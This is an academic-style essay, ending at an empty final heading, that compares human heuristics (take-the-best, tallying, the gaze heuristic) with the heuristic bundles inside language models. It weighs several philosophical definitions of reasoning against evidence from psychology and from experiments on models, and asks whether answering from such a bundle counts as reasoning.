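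Gigerenzer and his colleagues added the "adaptive toolbox", a stock of heuristics that each suit certain situations. One is the gaze heuristic for catching a ball that is already high in the air. The player looks at the ball, starts running and adjusts speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. This lets the player reach the right place without calculating wind, spin or distance. The heuristic fails if the ball has only just left the bat, but the player can then change one part of it and run so that the ball's image rises at a constant rate.

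People also have to choose which heuristic to use, and memory narrows the choice, as it does for children who count when they can't recall a sum. Someone who has heard of only one of two tennis players can predict that this player will win, but someone who has heard of both needs a different heuristic. Picking the recognized player predicted Wimbledon matches in 2003 and 2005 at least as well as the official rankings did.

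### Which city is larger?

The best-known tool is "take-the-best", which Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested on the question of which of two cities has more people. It relies on cues, which here are facts that tend to go with a large population. The five cues in the table below come from slides for a Gigerenzer talk that the London School of Economics put online (LSE, 2008). The two cities and all the numbers are invented.

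| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposition site | 0.90 | No | No |
| Major-league soccer team | 0.85 | Yes | No |
| Intercity train line | 0.80 | No | Yes |
| State capital | 0.75 | No | Yes |
| University | 0.70 | No | Yes |

A cue's validity is how often it correctly picks the larger city when it distinguishes between two cities. If someone knows of 20 pairs in which only one city has a major-league team, and that city is larger in 17 of them, the team cue's validity is 17/20, or 0.85. Take-the-best has three rules.

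1. Search rule: go through the cues in order of validity.
2. Stopping rule: stop at the first cue that distinguishes between the cities.
3. Decision rule: infer that the city with that cue is larger.

Neither city is an exposition site, so the search moves to the next cue, whether a city has a soccer team. Only City A has one, so the search stops and the answer is City A. The three cues that favor City B don't affect the answer.

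An even simpler method, "tallying", gives every cue one vote and chooses City B by three votes to one. The environment determines which answer is more likely to be right. Suppose the best estimate of a city's size gives the soccer team 8 points, the train line 4, the state capital 2 and the university 1. The last three add up to 7, so they can never outweigh the soccer team, and take-the-best gives the same answer as adding up all the points. If each cue is worth 3 points instead, the last three add up to 9, and ignoring them is a mistake.

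Tallying matters for P2 because it is clearly a bundle of heuristics and would ordinarily count as reasoning, as would weighing rules of thumb to choose a flat. Take-the-best is a less exact counterexample to D2 because only one cue determines the answer.

### Why ignoring information can help

Gigerenzer and his colleagues found that both heuristics predicted new data more accurately than multiple regression, a standard statistical method that calculates the best weight for each cue. They had expected the heuristics to save effort but lose some accuracy. They compared the three methods on 20 sets of data about people, animals and economies. Each method learned from half of the data and then made predictions about the other half. Regression did fit the data it had learned from better than tallying did. Take-the-best needed only 2.4 cues on average, compared with 7.7 for the other two methods.

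Gigerenzer and Brighton explain this by splitting the error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = (bias)² + variance + noise.

When many people use the same method but learn from different samples, bias is the difference between their average prediction and the truth, and variance is how much their predictions differ from one another. Noise is the random part of the data, which no method can predict.

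Suppose the right answer is 10. People using a simple method give answers that average 9, with a variance of 1, so their mean squared error, leaving out noise, is 1² + 1 = 2. People using a more flexible method average 10, but with a variance of 4, so their error is 0 + 4 = 4. The flexible method is unbiased but makes worse predictions, because it fits the accidents of each sample as well as the real pattern.

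Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with a year of daily temperatures in London. They fitted curves of varying complexity to random samples of 30 days. More complex curves fitted those 30 days better, but a fairly simple curve (a polynomial of degree 4) best predicted the other days. They then invented a location where the true pattern was a polynomial of degree 3. A curve of degree 2 made better predictions there than one of degree 10, even though only the second could match that pattern.

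Take-the-best keeps variance low by ignoring the relationships between cues. For example, state capitals may be more likely to have universities, so learning that a city has a university adds less once someone knows it is a capital. A more careful version of the heuristic accounts for these relationships when ordering the cues. On the city problem, that version did worse than plain take-the-best and about as well as more complex methods. But when the researchers built an environment with unrelated cues of steeply declining importance, the careful version did better.

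So the advantage depends on the environment and the amount of data. In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network and other complex methods on the city problem, using a test that included cities the methods had already seen. The complex methods won once they had learned from more than about 40% of the cities. When Brighton repeated the test with only new cities, take-the-best won at every sample size.

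These results are good evidence that heuristics aren't always second-best, but they don't show that people should always use them. The results concern uncertain predictions from limited data, and the complex methods used for comparison are now old. Other methods can also reduce variance without ignoring cues. Gigerenzer and Brighton note that ridge regression, which shrinks the weights of cues, often improves predictions by reducing variance.

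### Heuristics as a source of error

Psychologists in the "heuristics and biases" tradition, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky started in the 1970s, view heuristics less favorably and identify them mainly by the mistakes they cause. Samuels, Stich and Bishop (2002), in *Ending the Rationality Wars*, describe one of the tradition's classic experiments. Participants learned that psychologists had interviewed either 30 engineers and 70 lawyers or 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. They then read a description of "Dick" that gave no clue to his profession. They should have put the chance that Dick was an engineer at 30% in the first group and 70% in the second, but the median answer in both groups was 50%.

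In another study, staff and students at Harvard Medical School estimated the chance that someone who tests positive for a disease has it. The disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, about one has the disease and about 50 healthy people test positive, so the chance is about 1 in 51, or 2%. Only 18% of them gave an answer close to this, and 45% said 95%.

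A chapter by Samuels and colleagues examines the dispute between Kahneman and Tversky's heuristics-and-biases tradition and evolutionary psychologists, with whom they group Gigerenzer. They argue that the two sides mostly agree once one ignores their rhetoric. The core claims of the heuristics-and-biases tradition are that people's judgments of probability often go wrong and that heuristics explain many of the errors. These claims don't require that people have *only* faulty heuristics, though some of the tradition's supporters appear to say so. Evolutionary psychologists hold that the mind contains many specialized systems that work best with information in the form in which our ancestors encountered it. Such a mind should make mistakes when information comes in a different form, so the two sides' core claims are compatible.

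This argument about how well people reason is persuasive, though some disagreements remain. Gigerenzer and Brighton complain that Kahneman and Tversky's "representativeness", or judging by similarity, is too vague to test. Psychologists have used it to explain both why gamblers expect a run of reds to end and why basketball fans expect a run of successful shots to continue.

P2 doesn't depend on which side of this argument is right, because both sides treat using heuristics as reasoning. Samuels and colleagues define the heuristics in Kahneman and Tversky's theory as "rules of thumb that we employ when reasoning".

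### What an ideal adviser would recommend

The philosopher Karlan (2021), in *Reasoning with heuristics*, goes further and argues that using heuristics is a rational achievement. The argument has two premises.

- Heuristic reasoning often gives people with limited abilities the most accurate conclusions they can reach.
- In these situations, accuracy matters more than anything else for being rational.
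- So heuristic reasoning is often the most rational option for such people.

Karlan calls this a "local rational maximum". A perfect reasoner could do better by considering all the evidence, but people who try this often get confused and do worse. A heuristic that someone can use properly should therefore be compared with their own flawed attempts to follow the ideal rule.

To support this, Karlan imagines an ideal adviser who knows your abilities and circumstances and wants you to form accurate beliefs. The adviser would recommend what works best for you, even if a perfect reasoner would do something else. Karlan also answers the objection that doing your best needn't be an achievement. A host who can't tell gasoline from gin may have an excuse for serving gasoline, but hasn't achieved anything. Karlan replies that heuristics are different because they produce accurate conclusions in suitable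 environments.

The adviser's recommendation depends heavily on which options are available. Someone comparing two cities from memory might do best to use take-the-best, but someone with a phone should look up their populations. Karlan takes a similar view of the recognition heuristic, by which people who have heard of Munich but not Dortmund conclude that Munich is larger. Karlan regards the heuristic as a good way to guess when no better information is available, but not as a good way to form beliefs. The adviser might also recommend the odd-or-even check to someone who needs to reject 6 × 4 = 23 quickly, but anyone with a pencil and a minute to work out 226 − 68 should use column subtraction.

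The adviser also knows more about the environment than the person does. Recognition works fairly well when Americans compare American cities, but Karlan cites evidence that it works much less well when they compare cities in different countries. Good advice would have to include these exceptions, and the person would have to notice when one applied. The philosopher Adam Morton similarly objects that only someone less limited than the person could know which patterns of thinking are best for them. Karlan replies that research on "resource-rational" thinking, which studies the best use of limited time and memory, is working out what those patterns are. Such research would justify the heuristic, but it wouldn't show that the person using it knows when to trust it.

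A bigger problem for P2 is that an adviser who cares only about accuracy would also recommend methods that aren't reasoning, such as asking an expert. The recommendation therefore shows only that a method is good. To show that it is reasoning, Karlan relies on a definition of reasoning as a rule-based transition from beliefs or similar states to a conclusion, which tallying easily meets. Karlan acknowledges that some philosophers also require the reasoner to actively take the premises to support the conclusion, and that they wouldn't count these transitions as reasoning.

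### Text as an environment

If a heuristic should be judged by its fit to an environment, we need to know what a language model's environment is. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the text on which developers train the model, where the model's main problem is to predict the next word. The paper compares this to the human taste for sweet and fatty food, which helped people when such food was scarce but harms them now that it is easy to get. Similarly, a habit that helps a model predict text may cause mistakes when a user wants something else.

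They tested this on tasks in which probability shouldn't matter. One was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12, though the two are equally easy to decode by the rule. GPT-4 correctly decoded one sentence, about something not being planned from the beginning, when the shift was 13. When the shift was 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

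GPT-4 was also more accurate when the correct answer was a likely sequence of words. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was likely, but only 13% when it was unlikely. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones. It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

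Favoring likely sentences is a sensible heuristic for predicting text, much as it helps a person read a smudged letter. It is a bad heuristic for decoding a cipher, because the rule completely determines the answer. GPT-4's sentence about the apocalypse is good English but has almost nothing to do with the message. Favoring likely text may also partly explain why the models that de Varda and colleagues tested did so much better with 44 + 22 than with the same sum in words, if sums in training text are usually written in digits.

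The training environment has changed since the GPT-4 results. Developers now also reward reasoning models for correct solutions, so predicting text is no longer the only thing that shapes them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 in a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, and found large improvements, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word. But o1 still did better, and used fewer thinking tokens, on likely examples and tasks than on unlikely ones.

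*Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a way of generating better instructions for models, including how to handle a shift that goes past the end of the alphabet. Performance on ciphers improved more for the less common shifts. The instructions also helped two weaker reasoning models, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini at low effort. We would expect this if the models could follow the general rule but tended to rely on habits that suited the common cases. These results don't show how today's strongest models decode ciphers.

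These mistakes don't by themselves support the denial argument. Karlan points out that human heuristics also become much less accurate outside normal environments, and many famous experiments on human irrationality work by taking people out of those environments. A person who misjudges the medical test is still reasoning, so a mistake on a rare cipher can't alone show that a model isn't reasoning.

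The model's environment is also closer to people's than "internet text" might suggest, because much of the text is about the world people live in. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) used language models to generate learning and decision tasks with realistic statistics, then derived a computational model adapted to those tasks. That model predicted people's individual choices better than established psychological models did. Text therefore seems to preserve a good deal of the structure that human thinking is adapted to.

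### Defending models as psychologists have defended people

The philosopher David Thorstad has applied the defences of human heuristics to language models. In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, he discusses three supposed biases and argues that if an explanation excuses people for something, it should also excuse a model that does the same thing.

In the Wason selection task, four cards show an ace, a king, a two and a seven, and people choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with an ace on one side has a two on the other. Only an ace paired with something other than a two would break the rule, so the logical choice is the ace and the seven. Far fewer than 10% of people choose these cards in the original version of the task, and many choose the ace and the two. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater defended this choice in 1994. They argued that people want to know whether aces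 tend to go with twos, and showed that, assuming both are rare, turning over the ace and the two is the most informative way to find out.

Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, also often turned over cards like the two, and it made the logical choice at most about half the time in any version of the task. Thorstad argues that Oaksford and Chater's defence applies to Chinchilla at least as well as to people. But the rule mentions the ace and the two, so Chinchilla could have picked them by simple word matching. The defence shows that the choice can be reasonable, but it doesn't show that Chinchilla reached it in a reasonable way.

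In another case, researchers trained GPT-3 to classify descriptions of drug interactions into five categories. In the data, 85.2% of the descriptions belonged to the "no interaction" category. The researchers then replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and argued that an unbiased model should choose each category 20% of the time. After training on all the data, GPT-3 chose "no interaction" about 72% of the time. Thorstad replies that a model with no other information *should* rely on how common each category is, and that GPT-3 relied on this too little if anything. This is a good reply to the 20% standard, but it doesn't justify the results of a version trained on only 100 examples, which chose "no interaction" about 98% of the time, more often than the category's 85.2% share.

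In the third case, models that write code made more mistakes when researchers put a tempting but wrong solution before the problem. Thorstad points out that the models had learned mostly from helpful prompts, so they had reason to treat the extra code as relevant. This defence is ecological because the same habit would usually help a programmer who supplied useful code.

In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, a post about an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad (2024) accepts that models show real and undesirable framing effects. They favor different responses to a disease depending on whether the description says how many people will live or how many will die. Thorstad's case studies don't depend on whether models reason, so readers who think models don't reason can take the argument to be only about outputs. The argument therefore supports judging people's and models' answers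 by the same standards, but not the further claim that both reach those answers by reasoning.

Thorstad also suggests that an apparent bias shared by very different systems is some evidence that the bias is a rational response to the problem. But language models learn from human writing, so they could have copied the bias. Mukherjee and Chang (2024), in *Heuristic Reasoning in AI*, distinguish this "mimetic" absorption of heuristics from "instrumental" use, in which a model takes a shortcut when it lacks the resources for a full analysis.

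Mukherjee and Chang tested a model on versions of the Linda problem, in which people read a description of a politically active woman and often judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The model never made the mistake when only Linda's name was changed. When it was shown a paragraph about some interest and asked about the writer's job and interests, it made the mistake 73% of the time in one version and 96% in another. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that the model had learned to avoid the mistake in its famous form but had absorbed the underlying human heuristic. They also found what looked like instrumental use on a different task, which required repeated steps of reasoning. The model analysed the problem fully when it could, but switched abruptly to simple heuristics when the load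 became too great.

### Whole procedures and fragments

One can object that the heuristics in Gigerenzer's toolbox are nothing like the rules inside a language model, and that calling both "heuristics" makes people and models seem more alike than they are. Take-the-best is a complete procedure for answering a question, and people can use it in one situation and drop it in another. The neuron in Llama3-8B that promotes results between 150 and 180 doesn't produce an answer by itself.

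A rule's size doesn't determine whether it fits its environment. The range neuron fits if raising the scores of those numbers helps the model predict text, and training tends to strengthen rules that help with prediction. The toolbox also contains fragments, such as a stopping rule, which doesn't answer any question until someone combines it with a search rule and a decision rule.

The reply is right about size, but how the fragments combine also matters. Take-the-best uses one cue and ignores the rest. Llama3-8B adds up contributions of different strengths from many neurons, which is closer to the weighing and adding that Gigerenzer and Brighton contrast with simple heuristics. Although each neuron's rule ignores most of the information about a problem, the whole bundle may use a lot of it. So we can't apply Gigerenzer's evidence that simple strategies make better predictions to the model's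 bundle just because researchers call its parts heuristics.

That evidence also doesn't apply to subtraction. Ignoring information can improve a prediction when data are noisy or scarce, but 226 − 68 has no noise. A heuristic can be faster or easier than column subtraction, but not more accurate. The same is true of the odd-or-even check. In arithmetic, the best defence of heuristics is Karlan's point about limited abilities. A model that has to give its answer in the next token may do better with its bundle of heuristics than with a poor attempt at the column method, though nobody has shown this. If it is allowed to write out the steps, an ideal adviser would probably tell it to.

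Fit to an environment also can't be what makes using a heuristic count as reasoning. One of Gigerenzer and Brighton's examples is an ant that measures a possible nest by running around inside it, leaving a scent trail, and counting how often it crosses that trail on a second visit. The ant crosses the trail about twice as often in a nest half the size, so the heuristic works very well, but few people would say the ant is reasoning about area. A person who tallies reasons for thinking one city is larger than another is a much better example for P2, but something other than fit must make the difference.

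## Which definitions of reasoning would exclude people as well

An ant that measures a nest and a person who tallies reasons both use a heuristic that suits the environment, but most people would say that only the person is reasoning. Explaining the difference requires a definition of reasoning, and so does defending D2, the premise that answering from a heuristic bundle isn't reasoning. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several, and some of those that exclude language models also exclude much of what people do.

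A useful definition of reasoning should exclude a giant lookup table, because otherwise reasoning would just mean giving the right outputs. It should also include ordinary people making ordinary inferences, because the word exists to describe such inferences.

### The giant table and the wet streets

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its programmers list every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. It always responds sensibly, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever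 reply in advance.

Block uses "intelligence" to mean something like the possession of thought or reason, so the example applies to reasoning too. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man looks like a genius until someone learns his method. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. But both sides agree that the machine isn't intelligent, so the constraint holds either way.

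Block calls it chauvinism to deny intelligence to Martians merely because their minds process information differently from ours. He thinks his lookup table lacks a certain "richness", which may have something to do with applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning, but he admits that he can't say much more. A bundle of heuristics isn't obviously poor in the same way. Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses one small fact about 6 + 9 in sums, astronomical tables and citations, while each entry in Block's table is useful only in conversations that begin in one particular way. Anyone who wants to disqualify bundles of heuristics therefore needs a further argument.

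*What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) gives an example of an ordinary inference. A man wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. Including this case doesn't assume P2, the premise that people are reasoning when they answer from heuristic bundles, because the example doesn't depend on a bundle having produced his conclusion.

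Four further cases help to compare the definitions:

- a lookup table that contains the answer to 226 − 68
- a language model that answers 226 − 68 directly, from its heuristic bundle
- an adult who rejects 6 × 4 = 23 because the product has to be even
- an adult who does column addition on paper

### Carrying out a correct general algorithm

On the strictest definition, reasoning means carrying out an algorithm. This makes D2 true, because a bundle of heuristics doesn't guarantee the right answer. But looking up an entry in a table of subtractions for the numbers from 0 to 1,000 would count as reasoning, because it is a fixed procedure that guarantees the right answer for those numbers. To exclude the table, the definition has to require a *general* algorithm, one that can go beyond a stored list of cases. As far as anyone knows, the model's bundle doesn't meet that requirement, though column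 addition does.

The parity check is harder to classify. It is an algorithm for deciding whether a product has the right parity, and its rejections are always right, but it can't decide whether a multiplication is correct, since it accepts 6 × 4 = 22. One could describe parts of a model's bundle just as generously, because a group of neurons that always gets the last digit right is an algorithm for last digits. But the adult needs only the parity to reject 23, while the model has to produce the whole of 158.

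A bigger problem is that most everyday reasoning doesn't guarantee its conclusions. *Reasoning, Defeasibility, and the Taking Condition* (Valaris, 2020) gives the example of Jacinta, who hears the doorbell and concludes that Amit is home. She may know that he left without his keys and should be back from dropping off the children. Her conclusion is reasonable but could be wrong, and new information could make it unreasonable without showing that any of her premises is false. Similarly, someone who knows that Tweety is a bird can reasonably infer that Tweety can fly, but not after learning that Tweety is an emu. The general-algorithm definition, which excludes any bundle of heuristics, also excludes reasoning like Jacinta's.

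Bhatt (2025) proposes a strict condition on results instead of procedures. A system can reason about a class of problems only if it solves them correctly in every logically equivalent form. Models that can add 44 and 22 but not "forty-four" and "twenty-two" fail this test, and so do the children in Recife who could work out the price of four coconuts at a stall but not on paper.

### Following form, whatever the content

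It seems more plausible to require that a reasoner follow the form of a problem regardless of its content. "X is bigger than Y" implies "Y is smaller than X" for any X and Y, so someone who follows form should do equally well with seas, puddles and made-up words. Critics of language models often assume something like this, according to Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. These critics doubt that models really reason because they sometimes use simple heuristics or do better with common numbers.

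The Wason selection task tests whether people reason according to logical form. Participants choose which cards to turn over to check a rule, such as that a card with an ace on one side has a two on the other. Few choose the ace and the seven, the only cards shown that could break this rule. Even mathematics undergraduates and academic mathematicians have scored below 50% on abstract versions.

Many more people succeed when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". They check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logical form is the same as before.

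In *On the natural selection of reasoning theories*, Cheng and Holyoak (1989) changed the story but kept the rule almost the same. In three of their four versions, members of an invented tribe who go out at night must tie a piece of volcanic rock around one ankle.

| What participants read | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| The rock protects against evil spirits, and a priest sells it at a high price | 86% |
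| The rock protects against evil spirits and costs nothing | 86% |
| No tribe, only a rule that hazardous activity H requires protection P | 62% |
| The rock is a strange custom with no explanation | 28% |

Between 34 and 37 people answered each version. The free-rock and strange-custom versions stated the rule in identical words, so the difference of 58 percentage points presumably came from the story. In the strange-custom version, 78% of participants chose the person without a rock, but 47% chose the person wearing one, who couldn't have broken the rule.

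Cheng and Holyoak explain the results by "schemas", sets of rules that people associate with a type of situation, such as needing permission or taking a precaution. One rule in the permission schema is that if the precondition isn't met, the action must not be taken, which directs attention to the person without a rock. Participants did just as well when the rock was free and no exchange was involved, although the psychologist Leda Cosmides had argued that people are good at detecting cheats in social exchanges. On either theory, people succeed by using knowledge of a particular kind of situation. The 62% for the abstract precaution shows that this knowledge can be fairly general, but it is still knowledge about precautions rather than about logical form.

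Lampinen and colleagues compared people and several language models on three tasks, using new problems that the models could not have seen in training. One task was to judge whether arguments were valid. For example, if every student reads and some readers write essays, it doesn't follow that some students write essays, because the readers who write essays might not be students. People often accept this argument anyway, but they are much less likely to accept it with "are professors" in place of "write essays". People and models all showed this bias, judging more accurately when the logic agreed with common expectations about the world. On simpler problems, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, both did well and content had no detectable effect on accuracy. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*, the 2022 version of the study by Dasgupta, Lampinen and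 colleagues, had found that the model Chinchilla did no better than chance on comparisons that contradict common knowledge, though some prompts improved its results considerably.

In the third task, the Wason task, everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so random choices would be right one time in six. Overall, people did no better than chance. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, did beat chance, but only with realistic rules. The models generally did better than the people and also tended to do best with realistic rules, but they made different mistakes. People tended to choose the two cards that the rule mentions, while models more often chose a card to which the rule didn't apply, such as a king when the rule is about aces. So the same effect of content may have different causes in people and models.

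These models are now old, though Lampinen and colleagues saw similar effects in several newer Gemini models. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes a possible parallel in reasoning models. It used a simple classifier to read from a model's internal activity whether the steps of a solution were valid. For some solutions that reached a correct answer by invalid steps, the classifier's output drifted towards "valid" as the model evaluated them. This resembles how people accept a bad argument for a conclusion they believe, although here the answer was correct.

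If reasoning must be indifferent to content, people often aren't reasoning when they judge rules and arguments. A weaker definition would require only the ability to follow form under good conditions. Many people would meet it, but models might too, since writing a chain of thought helped strong models with arbitrary and nonsense versions of the Wason task. Lampinen and colleagues suggest treating abstract reasoning as a graded ability in people and models alike. Another definition requires systematicity, which means that anyone who can solve one problem can solve others with the same structure. This would also exclude people, since their success on the rock problem fell from 86% to 28% with no change in structure.

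This definition doesn't exclude heuristic bundles as such either. The parity rule and column addition both work no matter what is being counted. The model's bundle is partly like this. Naganna and colleagues found that many of the same neurons handle a sum in symbols, in a word problem and in code. But models can fail when the numbers are written as words, so they follow form only partly.

### Taking valid steps

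Lawrence and Maasch (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, define reasoning as a process in which a system applies rules to its beliefs and evidence. Each step has the form

new beliefs = rule(old beliefs, evidence).

A step is valid if it comes from applying one of the system's rules exactly, "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes". They use the term "reasoning zombie" for a system that talks like a reasoner but has no mechanism for applying rules this way. They don't try to settle whether current models reason, and they make no claims about people, so this report's comparison with people goes beyond how they use the definition.

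Under this definition, a system's steps are valid if it applies each rule exactly, even if it learned the rules from data, chooses among them at random and reaches false conclusions. So if someone tallies reasons for thinking that one city is larger than another, they are reasoning as long as they count correctly. Tallying is a heuristic bundle, so if this definition is right, D2 is false.

The giant table also seems to qualify, because "Find the question and give the answer beside it" is a rule that a machine can apply exactly. Lawrence and Maasch want to distinguish reasoning from memorization, but their formal definition allows any function from beliefs and evidence to new beliefs. Valaris makes a similar complaint about philosophers who explain reasoning as following rules, arguing that their explanation is empty if any repeatable pattern can be a rule. The definition needs some limit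 on what a rule can be.

If a definition of reasoning requires applying a rule exactly but doesn't specify the rule, whether Llama3-8B reasons when it solves 226 − 68 depends on which rule we choose. The model always applies its whole learned function exactly, layer by layer. But it doesn't apply the rule "subtract the second number from the first" exactly, because it sometimes gets the answer wrong. It doesn't apply its separate heuristics exactly either, since some neurons fail to respond to problems that fit their rule.

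A definition that requires applying rules exactly also excludes people whenever they make a mistake, which is often. Someone who forgets to carry in column addition hasn't applied the rule exactly, so on this definition the faulty step isn't reasoning. We would normally say that this person reasoned but made a mistake.

Højer makes the complaint about logical consistency more precise by describing language models as "Markov kernels". A kernel assigns to each context *x* a probability for every possible next token, written κ(· | *x*). Suppose *t* is a change of wording that leaves the logic alone, such as a change of names. A consistent system should then satisfy

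distance between κ(· | *x*) and κ(· | *t*(*x*)) ≤ ε

for a very small ε. Training doesn't enforce this condition.

This is a fair description of what training does and doesn't guarantee, but the mathematics alone can't exclude models from reasoning. A program that does column subtraction perfectly is also a kernel, which gives the right answer a probability of 1. The case against models therefore depends on the size of ε, and people's ε isn't small either. For example, many people judge an argument differently when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", even though its logic is unchanged.

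Researchers can also look for valid steps in what a system writes. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends this for claims about reasoning ability, preferably with mechanical checks such as verifying each calculation or running a proof checker. Column addition on paper and a model's chain of thought could both pass. Direct answers and quick parity judgements leave no steps to check. Written steps are also imperfect evidence of the process behind them. Quanta Magazine reports a 2025 study in which 30–60% of the "thinking steps" in several openly available reasoning models had minimal effect on their answers to math problems.

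### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Højer proposes describing what language models do as "inference", in the statistical sense of prediction. Philosophers usually use that word for something closer to reasoning, and they ask how it differs from one thought merely causing another. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, imagines a depressive who thinks "But there is so much suffering in the world" whenever he thinks that he is having fun. The content of his thought about having fun triggers the thought about suffering, but he isn't inferring one from the other.

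Boghossian's explanation is the "taking condition", under which a person infers a conclusion only if they take the premises to support it and draw it for that reason. The man who concludes that the streets are wet takes last night's rain to support that conclusion, but the depressive doesn't take his fun to support any conclusion about suffering.

The best-known objection is that this leads to an infinite regress, an argument that goes back to Lewis Carroll.

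1. The man believes that it rained, and that if it rained, the streets are wet.
2. To infer that the streets are wet, he has to take these beliefs to support that conclusion.
3. If this taking is just another belief, he seems to need an inference to get from it to the conclusion.
4. That inference requires another taking, and so on without end.

Boghossian replies that a general attitude can guide someone without a further inference. A tennis player may intend to play a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right, and then just act on that intention when the ball comes. This is a good answer to the regress, but it doesn't show that all inference involves taking. Wright (2012) thinks philosophers should drop the taking condition. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the condition can't plausibly explain all the knowledge people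 ordinarily gain by inference.

The condition can also seem too demanding, since people rarely think "these premises support that conclusion". Boghossian says they can take this to be so tacitly, much as they learn the rules for unlocking a phone explicitly and later follow them without thinking. He therefore counts the quick conclusions of adults, and those of children, as inferences. For example, a boy playing hide-and-seek is inferring if he sees a girl's bicycle against one tree and concludes that she is behind another.

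As Boghossian uses it, the taking condition excludes machines because, in his view, inference is an action for which we can hold someone responsible, and we don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning. This reason has nothing to do with heuristics or D2, since it would exclude a computer that does flawless column subtraction as well as a language model with a heuristic bundle. The same requirement excludes the calculations of the human visual system, because people don't control them.

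It is unclear whether the parity check meets this condition. Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, accepts the condition and denies that people infer when they read an emotion in someone's face, because they can't see how the judgement came about. He says misreading a face is more like a perceptual illusion than like bad reasoning. Rejecting 23 may be similar for people who report only that the equation looked wrong. If they tacitly take the evenness of 6 to rule out 23, they are inferring, but someone would need to explain how to detect a tacit taking.

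One account of tacit taking might even include machines. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue that rules built into a cognitive system's architecture are enough for tacit taking. According to Valaris, however, their account requires rules that respond to a representation's structure, not its content. A neuron that favours answers between 150 and 180 doesn't look much like such a rule.

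Harman (2011) argues in *Notes on Practical Reasoning* that formal logic isn't a theory of reasoning. "It rained" and "if it rained, the streets are wet" together imply that the streets are wet, but it doesn't follow that a person who believes both should also believe the streets are wet. Someone who can see that the streets are dry should give up one of the premises instead.

Harman thinks reasoning is mostly unconscious and almost certainly involves adjusting many beliefs in parallel until they fit together. He cites experiments in which people gave their general opinions about matters such as eyewitness identification and then judged a difficult legal case. They reached different verdicts but were very confident in them, and their general opinions had shifted to support the verdicts they reached.

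This is quite close to a heuristic bundle, in which many partial constraints jointly favour one answer. The comparison isn't exact, because the mock jurors also revised their starting opinions, whereas a model that answers 226 − 68 has no reason to revise the 226. But if Harman is right, people normally reason by combining many weak influences in parallel, so doing the same can't disqualify a model. He acknowledges that his view makes reasoning hard to distinguish from the other unconscious computation involved in perception. He also uses "reasoning" for something people do, so his account isn't a test that a machine could pass or fail.

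### Imitating successful reasoners

Kempt and Lavie argue that a system can learn to reason by imitating successful reasoners and then testing and revising its own steps, even if it doesn't fully understand the concepts involved. In their view, this "simulated reasoning" is a subset of what people do when they reason. Children often learn column addition similarly, by copying a teacher's steps before they understand why carrying works, and it would be odd to say they can't reason with it until they understand why.

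This is a sufficient condition for reasoning, so something that fails it may still be reasoning. A model that answers 226 − 68 directly doesn't test or revise written steps, and neither does an adult who quickly checks whether a number is odd or even. The proposal therefore doesn't settle whether either of them is reasoning.

A definition of reasoning has to exclude even a larger version of Block's table of stored conversations. The programmers could store conversations in which one speaker works through every problem aloud, makes a mistake and corrects it. The machine's earlier lines would even affect its later ones, because it searches for conversations that match everything said so far. But it could never write a step that the programmers hadn't stored. Imitation can count as reasoning only if it extends to problems for which nobody has supplied the solution.

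*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* argues that imitating reasoning, even fluently, is not the same as reasoning. It focuses on abduction, which means inferring an explanation. Someone who finds footprints by a window and a laptop missing may consider whether a burglar took it or a friend borrowed it, then decide which better explains the facts. The paper accepts that models can produce plausible explanations but says they don't check them against reality. A model that writes "let's think step by step" is reproducing a pattern that tends to precede correct answers in its training data. The paper concludes that models have a "stochastic" core, meaning one that works by probabilities, and only appear to perform abduction.

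The point about probabilities is weak. The paper itself notes that whether a process is stochastic can depend on how we describe it, and a model that always chooses the highest-scoring token uses no randomness when it answers. The point about checking is better, but it depends on the setting, since a model that runs its code and revises it after an error is checking its work against something outside the text. The paper replies that adding such tools only proves its point about the model alone. But people also rely on outside checks, and someone who guesses why the laptop is missing without investigating is still reasoning, though not very carefully.

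### The verdicts compared

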